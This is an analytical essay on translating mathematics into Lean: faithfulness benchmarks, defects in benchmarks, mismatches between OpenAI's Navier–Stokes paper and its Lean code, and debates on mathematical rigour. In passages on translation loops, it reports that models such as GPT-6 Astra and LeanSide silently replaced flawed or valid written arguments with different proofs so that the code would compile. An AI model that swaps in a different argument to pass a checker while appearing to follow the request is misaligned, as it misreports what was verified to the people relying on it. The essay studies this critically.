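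These were open models, much weaker than the best current ones. The scores also depend on a judging model that, in a separate test, agreed with people on only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions. Most translations failed because they did not compile, but the judge rejected about half of the best system's statements that did compile. Definitions need particular care because an error in one changes every later statement that uses it.

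*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in about 2,000 mismatched pairs of informal and formal statements into 28 classes in three groups.

| Group | What is wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The mathematical content | Reversed quantifiers, a wrong coefficient, a bound mistaken for a maximum |
| Constraint | The conditions under which the claim holds | A missing hypothesis, a variable that may be zero, a sum over the wrong range |
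| Implementation | Lean's reading of notation that looks right | Subtraction that stops at zero, division that discards the remainder, operators applied in an unexpected order |

Implementation errors are easy to miss because the Lean text looks like the textbook's. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to detect an error, name its class, find it in the code and correct it. On artificial errors like those in its training data, the model located the error 75% of the time and corrected it 73% of the time.

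Judging whether a formal statement is wrong is much easier than finding everything wrong with it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark in which experts linked phrases in 460 informal statements and their surrounding text to the corresponding Lean code. The experts marked each link as a match or a defect, and conditions that appeared only in the text or only in the code counted as defects. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on whole statements were 93.1% accurate, averaged over correct and defective ones. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. Someone who fixed only the defects it reported would therefore often leave others in place.

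Many defects can be detected only by reading text elsewhere in the source. For example, a linear algebra textbook states early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, but the translation of a later exercise in the benchmark ProofNet omits the real numbers. A judge who saw only the exercise could not detect the omission. Feng, Mao and colleagues tested whether models recognise such cases by withholding the context from statements whose fidelity depended on it. GPT-6 Astra gave a definite verdict in all but 28.2% of cases, where it recognised that it could not decide. With the context restored, it was nearly always right about the same statements.

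### Defects in standard benchmarks

People who build benchmarks make these mistakes too. *Ground False* (An, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 367 statements in ProofNet, a benchmark for both translators and provers. The audit found 104 false statements and another 100 that were not false but still differed from their sources, so 56% were wrong. A perfect prover would have exposed only about half of these errors, by refuting the false statements. In six other benchmarks, the share of wrong statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, which suggests that quality depends heavily on how carefully people prepared and reviewed the statements.

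Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings. For example, the 796 warnings about subtraction mark places where a program could not confirm that the first number is at least as large as the second. Lean could certify 398 of the findings as real defects, and half of these are the misuses of axioms and "sorry" in ProverBench. The totals count some problems more than once because several variants share them.

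Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of them before the corrections; afterward, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements weaker than intended raise scores because they are easier to prove. A benchmark with both kinds of defect can produce a plausible score by accident.

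### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

A formal statement can also be accurate but express a lesser theorem than the paper's main result. Buzzard counted about 38 OpenAI papers whose Lean code omits the main result, or 13% of the 290 that came with code. Some of that code proves only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is modest evidence in favour of formalization, but formalization doesn't protect against errors in a main theorem that the code omits.

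Sometimes a statement is too long to check easily once the definitions it depends on are included. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. Its statement takes only a few lines, but the file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Around 5,600 of those lines define the groups on the list, including the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, given without a proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

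### How far a proof vouches for its statement

The usual answer to these worries is that people only have to read the statement, which is normally far shorter than the proof. Nobody can read the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but number theorists could check Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. This helps less when the statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions. People can also miss errors in short statements. Most exercises in ProofNet take only a few lines of Lean, yet one of three reviewers gave the faulty matrix statement full marks.

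A proof also rules out some errors, because a sound checker with consistent axioms cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If a faulty definition left a real sporadic group off the list, the claim that the list contains every finite simple group would be false, and no proof could exist. But wrongly including a group that is not simple would leave that claim true. The proof would rule out this error only if the statement also included the claim that every group on the list is simple. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture has no proof, so it lacks this kind of evidence.

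A formal statement can be proved and still be trivial or weaker than intended. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124, from Paul Erdős's large collection of open problems, that was weaker than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. A long proof of a slightly weakened theorem would arouse no suspicion. A statement can also be provable because its hypotheses contradict each other. An early version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench required that no number below N be a period of a certain sequence. This was impossible under the definition it used, so the problem had a trivial solution.

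Definitions become more credible as people use them. If Mathlib's definition of a continuous function were wrong, people would probably have failed to prove some of the many theorems about continuity, and someone would have investigated. New definitions written for a single theorem haven't been tested this way. An AI system could generate test theorems for them, but it might build the same misunderstanding into them. Even a well-tested definition can be the wrong one for a particular sentence. Mathlib's subtraction and matrix inverse work as their designers intended, but using either produces a false translation when an author expects the textbook meaning.

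### Fetzer's argument about programs

Even an accurate formal statement is not enough when a theorem is about a physical object. The philosopher James Fetzer made this argument about computer programs in *Program verification* (1988), when many researchers hoped that proofs could replace much of the testing of software. He held that this idea confuses algorithms with running programs. People can prove what an algorithm does because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system, and people can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience. A proof about the program is therefore a proof about a model of the machine. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of what the machine will do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

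Ten computer scientists replied angrily in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers in the field did not claim absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that his target was the view of C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, who had written in 1969 that the consequences of running a program could in principle "be found out from the text of the program itself" by deduction. Fetzer also denied calling verification useless. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

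The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute a year later in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He describes a more substantial reply by Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is small enough to ignore, and that denying any relation between the two would make physical science impossible. They saw verification as a science that aims at accurate predictions. Barwise also discusses Dobson and Randell, who held that a proof of correctness shows only that a program is free of certain kinds of error.

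These replies concede Fetzer's main point that a proof cannot give mathematical certainty about a machine. Barwise also accepts it but rejects Fetzer's pessimism, because the same gap between model and reality exists wherever people apply mathematics. A computer is also easier to model than most things, since people designed it and know how it works. Barwise's view seems right. The mismatch in Lean's string function shows that the gap can cause problems in practice, but the remedy was to find and repair the mismatch, and proofs about the function's definition were still useful.

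Barwise blames much of the dispute on what he calls the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it describes. Even the quotation from Hoare is ambiguous in this way. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's reference to running a program "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

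John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, separated two kinds of requirement that people confuse in such disputes. His example in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) is a program that directs aircraft at an airport. One requirement, which concerns only the program's inputs and outputs, is that it must not clear an aircraft to land until it has received a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this requirement is a mathematical question about its text. The other requirement is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots' obedience. Proving that would require a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, and someone would have to establish by observation that the theory fits.

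Barwise thinks this is the harder problem, because many failures come from situations or users that the designers did not foresee. McCarthy adds that a formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted, and recommends redundant specifications. If people state the same requirement in two independent ways, trying to prove that the two agree can expose a mistake in either, but not a condition that both leave out.

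## Whether the formal proof is the proof that was written

Even when a formal statement matches the theorem in a paper, the proof that Lean accepts may not be the proof in the paper. Lean's kernel treats all proofs of a statement as equal and has no access to the written argument. This difference is unimportant to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but the point of checking a reasoning trace is usually to find out whether a particular argument holds up. If a translator corrects a faulty step while formalizing the trace, the flawed trace receives a certificate for a different argument.

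### A wrong proof and its correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example from school algebra. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. According to the written proof, −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root. Hence

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are nonnegative.

The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. Multiplying out the product gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial. At x = 0, for instance, p(x) is 1 and the product is −1. The claim about the factors is false too, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. In fact 1 is the double root, and the true factorization is

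p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the theorem follows.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument as Lean code that compiles. The model found the right multiplicities and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. The main line of such a proof could be:

```
have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
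```

The tactic "ring" multiplies out both sides and compares them. If this line used the written factorization, "ring" would fail and Lean would reject the proof. The model therefore could not fully satisfy the request, and it dropped the argument to produce code that compiles.

A model may also replace an argument that has nothing wrong with it. Another of their examples concerns a real symmetric matrix A, a square table of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. The theorem is that the trace of A² is at least 0. (The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal and has nothing to do with reasoning traces.)

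The written proof switches to coordinates in which A has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. This doesn't change the trace, so the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of the new diagonal entries, which are the eigenvalues of A. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof uses the original entries of A instead. It writes the trace of A² as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and by symmetry each product is the square of aᵢⱼ. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written proof gives 9 + 1 = 10, while the Lean proof gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

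Both proofs are correct, but the written one relies on the theorem that suitable coordinates always exist, and the Lean proof never uses that theorem. If the author had misstated it, Lean would still have accepted the translation.

### Why translators repair mistakes

Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop. The model starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof. It uses the written proof as a guide to write a Lean proof, which it revises until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the statement. If the written proof contains an essential error, no faithful translation can pass, so the loop can succeed only by producing a different proof.

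Telling the model to preserve errors does not fully solve the problem. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step, with a prompt telling it to keep the student's meaning even when that is wrong. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate more than ten times as high. In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose (swapping a matrix's rows and columns) and so multiplying matrices whose dimensions do not match. Lean cannot express such a product, so the statement did not compile, and the system revised it until it did.

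These errors do the most harm because they occur on incorrect steps, which a checker is meant to find. A wrong factorization can be translated into a false Lean statement that a prover can refute, but a product of mismatched matrices has no formal version. The translator must be able to report that and stop, as VeriCoT does when it marks a step "untranslatable".

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

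Arguments are also replaced in research mathematics. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes result as a paper of about 165 pages and a Lean formalization. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an unreleased model found the proof and a less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean version.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a smooth force that sets a fluid at rest moving so that its speed grows without limit in finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The formal theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth starting conditions and force allow no smooth solution that lasts forever with bounded energy. That theorem is proved, but it is still an open question whether the paper's intermediate claims are true and follow as it describes.

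Bastounis and colleagues compared two of these claims with the closest theorems in the Lean code, and neither matched.

#### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of the paper shows that for any function F with average zero on a torus, here a square with its opposite edges joined, there is a function whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma also bounds that function's derivatives up to order m, using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The bound in the Lean theorem requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

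Both proofs expand F as a Fourier series, a sum of waves. Each wave is labeled by a pair of integers k, and shorter waves have a larger |k|. Solving the equation means dividing each wave's coefficient by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/|k|. The coefficients of F must therefore shrink fast enough to compensate, and each extra derivative of F guarantees that they shrink faster by another factor of |k|.

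| Purpose | Derivatives in the paper | Derivatives in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding m derivatives of the solution | m | m |
| Compensating for the division | 1 | 1 |
| Making the sum over all waves converge | 3 | 4 |
| Total | m + 4 | m + 5 |

In two dimensions, the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)ˢ converges for any s greater than 2. Three derivatives are therefore enough for the third row, and the paper's count appears to be right. The Lean proof relies on a general lemma that requires four, so its estimate is weaker, though this matters little here because F is smooth. Lean has not confirmed the paper's estimate, but a reader can do so by hand.

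#### A different bound on the pressure

The other mismatch occurs in the proof that two solutions with the same force and starting conditions must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between the velocities. The aim is to show that w is zero, and one step bounds the contribution of the pressure near the edge of a region of radius R. Write B for a measure of the size of w in that region, A for a measure of how steeply w varies there, and C for a constant that does not depend on R. The two bounds are:

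Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once we multiply out the paper's version, but only the Lean bound contains A. The difference comes from how each proof bounds the Riesz transforms, the operators that express the pressure in terms of the velocities. The paper cites a theorem that limits how much these operators can enlarge a function when size depends on the integral of its 3/2 power. The Lean proof uses the version for squares, which is much easier to prove, but it then needs another inequality that involves the steepness of w and introduces A. The paper bounds B above in terms of A, but that cannot remove A from the Lean bound. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's holds at almost every time.

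If w is zero, both the pressure term and the paper's bound are zero, so the paper's inequality is true. But this doesn't justify the paper's derivation, because the paper uses the inequality to prove that w is zero. A Lean proof that uses a different argument can confirm that a written lemma is true without confirming the written argument for it.

#### How serious the mismatches are

Bastounis and colleagues call these differences mistranslations. That seems fair only if the Lean code was meant to check the paper line by line. A person or model that wants a formal proof of a theorem has good reason to take an easier route. OpenAI describes the contents of its code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers, and then lists the main theorems. That description doesn't imply that every lemma matches. Still, readers may well assume that a formalization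 released with a paper checks the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Reed (2026), in a news report for El-Balad.com, Hansen thinks it entirely possible that both versions solve the problem. Circelli complains that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". OpenAI does not appear to have published a detailed reply.

The evidence for the two mismatches is good. Bastounis and colleagues questioned GPT-6 Astra about them in prompts that already expressed suspicion, but the Lean code they quote shows both. After only a preliminary look, they also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

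For now, a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere can't cite the Lean proof for it. They can cite the five-derivative version, or check the paper's argument themselves.

### A problem harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation faces a limit in principle. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. Bastounis and colleagues show that a translator of mathematics can face a problem harder than the halting problem.

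A textbook author might take a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ and define N as the least natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. Suppose they then set r = 1/(N + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The identity is trivial, but r exists only if N does. For the polynomial 2x₁ + 2x₂ − n, N is 1 because two even numbers cannot add up to 1, so r is 1/2. For x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so neither N nor r exists. Lean's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes r equal to 1 in the second case, and Lean accepts the identity even though the r in the original text does not exist.

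A translator that must always give the right answer therefore has to decide whether N exists. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks such questions by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate before a condition that a program can test:

- "There is a step at which this program stops" is on the first level.
- "There is an n such that, for all x₁, …, xₖ, the polynomial is not zero" is on the second.
- Each further alternation adds a level.

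Bastounis and colleagues prove that deciding whether N exists is as hard as any question on the second level. No program can decide this for every polynomial, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. The proof requires k to be at least 9, because nine unknowns are enough to encode any program's behaviour in an equation. More elaborate definitions of N produce examples on every higher level.

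Bastounis and colleagues also use a related scale, the Solvability Complexity Index, which counts how many limits a solution requires. The halting problem has index 1. A program can guess that another program never stops, then change its answer if that program stops. Its guesses eventually settle on the truth, though we may not know when they have. Deciding whether N exists has index 2, and the questions from all levels together have an infinite index. They write that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem with a finite index.

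#### What the theorem implies for ordinary texts

The theorem assumes that one translator must handle every polynomial in the list, always giving either a faithful translation or the verdict that none exists. Ordinary texts rarely require this. A paper contains a limited number of definitions, and, as with Church and Turing's theorem about proofs, the particular cases may be easy. A careful author also proves that a least n exists before using it, which gives the translator a proof to translate. If the author has left that proof out, the text has a gap that a human reader may not be able to fill either.

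The difficulty also disappears if the translator may write "if such an n exists, then the identity holds" and report the existence of n as an unproved assumption. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator must sometimes report that it can't answer. Their claim that current methods of guessing and checking are "doomed to mistranslate" is too strong, because those methods could include this option.

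The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. Neither estimate depends on an object that might not exist, and the difference between four derivatives and five does not involve an undecidable question. A translation loop that rewards only acceptance by Lean is enough to explain the mismatches.

### Checking the written argument

Checking the written argument requires matching each claim and inference in the text with a formal counterpart. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pistis, a system that does this for Euclid's *Elements* and enforces six conditions.

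| Condition | Checked by |
|---|---|
| The steps together contain the whole written proof, in order | A script |
| Each step makes a single assertion | An expert |
| Each formal assertion and assumption matches the written one | An expert |
| The formal assertions follow the order of the text | A script |
| Any proposition that a step cites appears before that step | A script |
| The proof compiles without "sorry" | Lean |

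Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. He supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and reaches the absurd result that a smaller triangle equals a larger one. Lean accepts a short proof that instead compares the triangle with its mirror image, but that proof contains none of Euclid's steps. An earlier Lean version keeps his construction but leaves several of his sentences to an automatic tactic, which may use different reasoning. The Pistis version follows him sentence by sentence. It also has to prove his assumption that it doesn't matter which side is longer.

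When Pistis cannot prove a step, it tries to prove the step's negation or looks for a counterexample. Mao and colleagues report at least 52 gaps in the 92 propositions of the first three books, including two mistakes in the translated text's citations.

Under these conditions, the wrong factorization of p(x) would have to appear as a formal statement, which x = 0 would refute. The Navier–Stokes code would need the estimate with four extra derivatives and would have to prove the cited theorem on Riesz transforms before using it.

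Mao and colleagues argue that a formal proof cannot be perfectly faithful to the text, because it must supply steps that the text leaves out. A check should therefore report what the translator added separately from what it changed. Adding steps between two of the author's claims fills a gap, while changing or dropping a claim is a repair that leaves the original claim unchecked.

The main difficulty is how much of the experts' time the comparison takes. Euclid's proof about the triangle is about a dozen sentences long, whereas OpenAI's paper is about 165 pages. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model for the comparison. The model scores whether a Lean statement captures the same inference as the written step, with the same objects, direction and logical roles. The statement needs a high overall score, and each critical part must also pass its own threshold.

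Models have a mixed record at judging whether a formalization is faithful to the original. Meta announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into a Lean library of 45,000 declarations, with other models doing most of the fidelity checks. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who inspected the results. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but one of these users could not find a single one without a fatal error.

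It may take less work to discard the original text and have a model write a new one from the accepted Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check whether the new text matches the Lean code and the original argument. For a paper, matching the original may not matter, and the new text would at least be based on a valid proof. Rewriting doesn't help with a reasoning trace, because the aim is to judge what the model originally wrote.

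## Rigour and the claim that ordinary proofs stand for formal ones

Lean can confirm a theorem without confirming the argument its author wrote. Yet many mathematicians regard formal proof as the standard of correctness for written arguments. Burgess and De Toffoli, in *What is Mathematical Rigor?*, state this idea as the Standard View, which holds that a mathematical argument is a rigorous proof if and only if someone could in principle convert it into a formal derivation.

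Nobody expects mathematicians to convert their ordinary proofs into formal ones. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, traces the view that ordinary proofs stand for formal ones to the American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name. Bourbaki estimated that even the smallest proof at the start of its book on set theory would take several hundred signs to write out formally. The group therefore gave up formal language almost at once, but still claimed "perfect rigour" because it had shown how to get back to that language.

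The definition leaves open which derivation has to exist. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) distinguishes two readings. On the thin reading, a genuine proof of a theorem requires only that the theorem have some derivation. On the thick reading, it requires a derivation that corresponds to that particular proof, by representing the theorem adequately and tracking the proof's steps. The thin reading does not separate good proofs from bad ones. The proof in the previous section factored x³ − x² − x + 1 incorrectly but reached a true theorem, which has a derivation, so the flawed proof would meet the thin requirement. Anyone who wants the Standard View to define rigour for proofs, and not just for theorems, needs some version of the thick reading.

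### How a proof could stand for a derivation

Mac Lane described an ordinary proof as a sketch with enough detail for a "routine translation" into a formal one. Hamami takes "routine" to mean that an algorithm could do it, however long it took, and spells out how the algorithm would work. It relies on the shortcuts that mathematicians learn in training. A student who knows that a is even first needs several small logical steps to conclude that a = 2c for some whole number c. Later the student does this in one step, but could still give the longer argument. The translation reverses the training:

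1. Expand every step that a trained reader can't accept at once into steps that the reader can accept.
2. Replace each learned shortcut or theorem with the argument that originally justified it, until only basic rules and axioms remain.
3. Rewrite the result in a formal system.

Hamami argues that any proof mathematicians have properly judged rigorous will survive this procedure, because they have already done the first stage in their heads and their training supplies the second. This would explain how people who can't list the axioms of set theory can meet a formal standard. But the argument depends on an empirical claim about how people read proofs, as Hamami accepts. *Rigor and formalization* (2024) objects that the account needs controversial assumptions about knowledge and the mind. One doubtful assumption is that mathematicians know a justification for everything they use. Many cite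 theorems whose proofs they have never read, so the material needed for the second stage may be spread across the profession.

The philosopher Jody Azzouni (2004) makes a weaker claim, that an ordinary proof indicates that a derivation exists but need not be an abbreviation of it. According to *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026), his main reason is that this explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct, because they accept the ones that successfully indicate a derivation. *Interpreting Naproche* (Carl and Koepke) offers some support with a program that uses cues in the text to turn simple proofs in ordinary language into derivations.

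The claim that ordinary proofs stand for formal ones doesn't fully explain why referees agree about proofs. Nobody has written a formal derivation for most theorems, and an unwritten text can't cause two referees to reach the same verdict. The existence of a derivation might still explain why the referees are right, but their agreement must come from something they have, such as shared training. *Rigour and Proof* (Tatton-Brown, 2023) starts with how people learn to read and write valid proofs.

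Jeremy Avigad, another defender of the Standard View, worries about reliability, because a single wrong step invalidates a derivation. If a reader had a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging 100 steps correctly would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 400 steps it would be below 2%. Avigad answers that mathematicians write proofs so that small errors do little damage. They divide proofs into lemmas that readers can check separately, state general claims that readers can test on familiar examples, and often know several routes to the same result. If three independent routes each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64.

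This is a convincing account of how fallible people produce reliable mathematics. But none of these habits involves formal derivations, and an opponent of the Standard View could accept them all. They support the view only if we add that arguments which survive such scrutiny can also be formalized.

### Objections from mathematical practice

Fenner Tanswell objects that one ordinary proof can have many different formalizations. Anyone who holds that a proof's correctness depends on a formal derivation must therefore explain which derivation it depends on, and what prevents the proof from corresponding to both a correct formalization and an incorrect one.

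An example from DeDeo and Duede shows that this can happen, although they use it for another purpose. Suppose that N is the largest prime number, and let M be one more than the product of all the numbers from 1 to N. No number from 2 to N divides M. Therefore M is prime, and since M is larger than N, this is a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede call the inference to "M is prime" a mistake, and in general it is. If N = 5, then M = 121, which is not divisible by any number from 2 to 5 but equals 11 × 11.

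But the argument has assumed that N is the largest prime, so if M were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than N, and it has none. A translator could reasonably use this assumption, which makes the step valid, or use only the reason stated in the text, which makes it invalid.

Hamami replies to Tanswell that the derivations that count are those the routine translation would produce. In this example, what it produces depends on how a typical reader would expand the step, so the answer again rests on facts about readers. Avigad sees the multiplicity as an advantage, because a proof that could lead to many derivations is more likely to lead to at least one. That is a good reply on whether the theorem has a derivation, but it doesn't settle whether this particular text was rigorous.

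Michael Detlefsen points out that mathematicians make the rigour of their proofs clear without writing them in a way that makes formalizing them obvious or routine. He takes this as a sign that rigour and formalization are independent concerns. Hamami replies that the Standard View states a condition that rigorous proofs meet, and does not describe how people recognise them. A jeweller can identify gold by its colour and weight, although what makes it gold is the number of protons in its atoms. Hamami's reply seems right. It would also be odd, if the two concerns were independent, that proofs mathematicians consider rigorous can so regularly be formalized.

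The same distinction answers a regress argument in Larvor's *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge* (2016). Larvor argues that if a proof of a theorem is really an argument that a derivation exists, then the derivation's existence is a new mathematical conclusion that must itself be established. On Hamami's version, readers judge the proof by ordinary means and only afterwards infer that a derivation exists.

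#### Conviction from the steps alone

Easwaran, in *Probabilistic proofs and transferability*, proposes instead that an acceptable proof must be transferable, meaning that a relevant expert should become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps. This explains why mathematicians reject proofs that rest on chance, even when the chance of error is tiny. For example, one primality test uses a randomly picked number, and a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks. If a number passes for 50 random picks, it is almost certainly prime. But a reader of such a proof can't confirm that the author picked at random and didn't discard a failure.

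Critics of the Standard View argue that transferability matters at least as much as formalizability. The two are compatible, since every step of a derivation is open to inspection. But a very long proof can be formalizable, and even formalized, without being transferable, because no expert could consider all its steps in a lifetime.

### Acceptance as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made a different case against program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* in 1979, nine years before Fetzer's attack. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work. Formal verifications of programs, they argued, would never earn trust this way, because the programs keep changing and the verifications are too long and tedious for anyone to want to read.

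They acknowledged the limits of this process. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, quotes their remark that only a tiny fraction of published theorems "come to be understood and believed by any sizable group of mathematicians". This weakens their case, because if most theorems get little scrutiny, the social process provides little assurance about them, and a machine that checks every step could provide much more.

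*Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, had a similar target. In a later note, its author praised the paper's observations but thought it drew the wrong conclusions by offering a choice between ignoring verification altogether and accepting an unrealistic version that only its most naive supporters defended.

Defenders of the Standard View can accept nearly all of this sociology, because how a community comes to believe a theorem is a separate matter from what makes the proof correct. De Millo and colleagues were right that trust needs a community, but the events of 2026 suggest that its members don't have to read a machine-checked proof. With the Riemann hypothesis, people still examined the statement and the checkers, but they didn't read the 17 million lines of proof.

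### Weatherall and Wolfson's argument

Weatherall and Wolfson go further than these critics, claiming that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. A proof is formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. It has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in mathematical practice.

#### Why correctness might not be sufficient

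The first half of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof has epistemic value only if it helps mathematicians achieve their goals, above all understanding mathematical structures.
2. It can do so only if the theorem interests them and the proof helps them understand why it holds.
3. A formally correct proof may establish something of no interest, or do so in a way that nobody can follow.
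4. Formal correctness is therefore not sufficient for epistemic value.

The third premise is easy to grant, because a program could derive the sums of random 40-digit numbers all day and no mathematician would want the results. The second premise is too strong. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they could drop that assumption once they had good reason to believe a proof of the hypothesis, whether or not anyone understood it. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that just knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others, but they still treat a contribution to understanding as necessary. Their conclusion doesn't need that claim, because the example of the useless sums is enough to establish it.

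#### Why correctness might not be necessary

The most direct way to show that correctness is unnecessary would be to produce a proof that mathematicians accept as free of errors but that no system can formalize. Weatherall and Wolfson argue for weaker claims instead. They doubt that anyone could produce such a proof, because logicians could always devise another system if the existing ones failed.

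One objection to the Standard View is that no particular system sets the standard for rigour. Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. As Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires, his proof uses a principle that goes beyond those axioms, in this case a form of induction, yet logicians value the proof highly. This counts against tying rigour to one fixed system, but most versions of the Standard View allow a choice of system.

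They also observe that mathematicians accept results without formalizing them and almost never settle a dispute by formalizing the contested argument. This is historically accurate, but it was already less true in 2026, as the Riemann hypothesis shows.

Their most original evidence is a set of mistakes that advanced mathematics more than most correct proofs do.

| Work | What was wrong | What followed |
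|---|---|---|
| Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) and its supplements | A claim that a three-dimensional space with the same homology (an algebraic record of holes) as a sphere must be a sphere | Poincaré's own counterexample, the Poincaré conjecture, and work that earned three Fields Medals and a fourth that the winner declined |
| Lev Pontrjagin's 1938 work on maps between spheres | A wrong calculation of the groups that classify them | The Pontrjagin–Thom construction and the theory of cobordism, now basic tools of topology |
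| Solomon Lefschetz's work on shapes defined by polynomial equations | Faulty proofs, though people joked that the theorems were always true | Hodge theory and the Hodge conjecture |
| Gottlob Frege's derivation of arithmetic from logic (1893 and 1903) | Axioms that lead to a contradiction, as Bertrand Russell pointed out | Axiomatic set theory and, later, the theorems of Gödel and Turing |

Frege's case doesn't fit the argument well. He wrote in a formal language with explicit rules, and a proof checker built for that system could have accepted his derivations. The fault was in an axiom. His example shows that formally correct work in an inconsistent system can be valuable, which is a different point. The other three cases are better evidence, since Poincaré, Pontrjagin and Lefschetz made mistakes by the ordinary standards of mathematics.

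Weatherall and Wolfson locate the value of proof in the whole activity of defining, conjecturing, attempting and correcting, to which mistaken arguments contribute in the same way as correct ones. This is their answer to an obvious objection they anticipate, that a failed proof isn't a proof and so its value is not the value of a proof.

#### Formal systems built to fit practice

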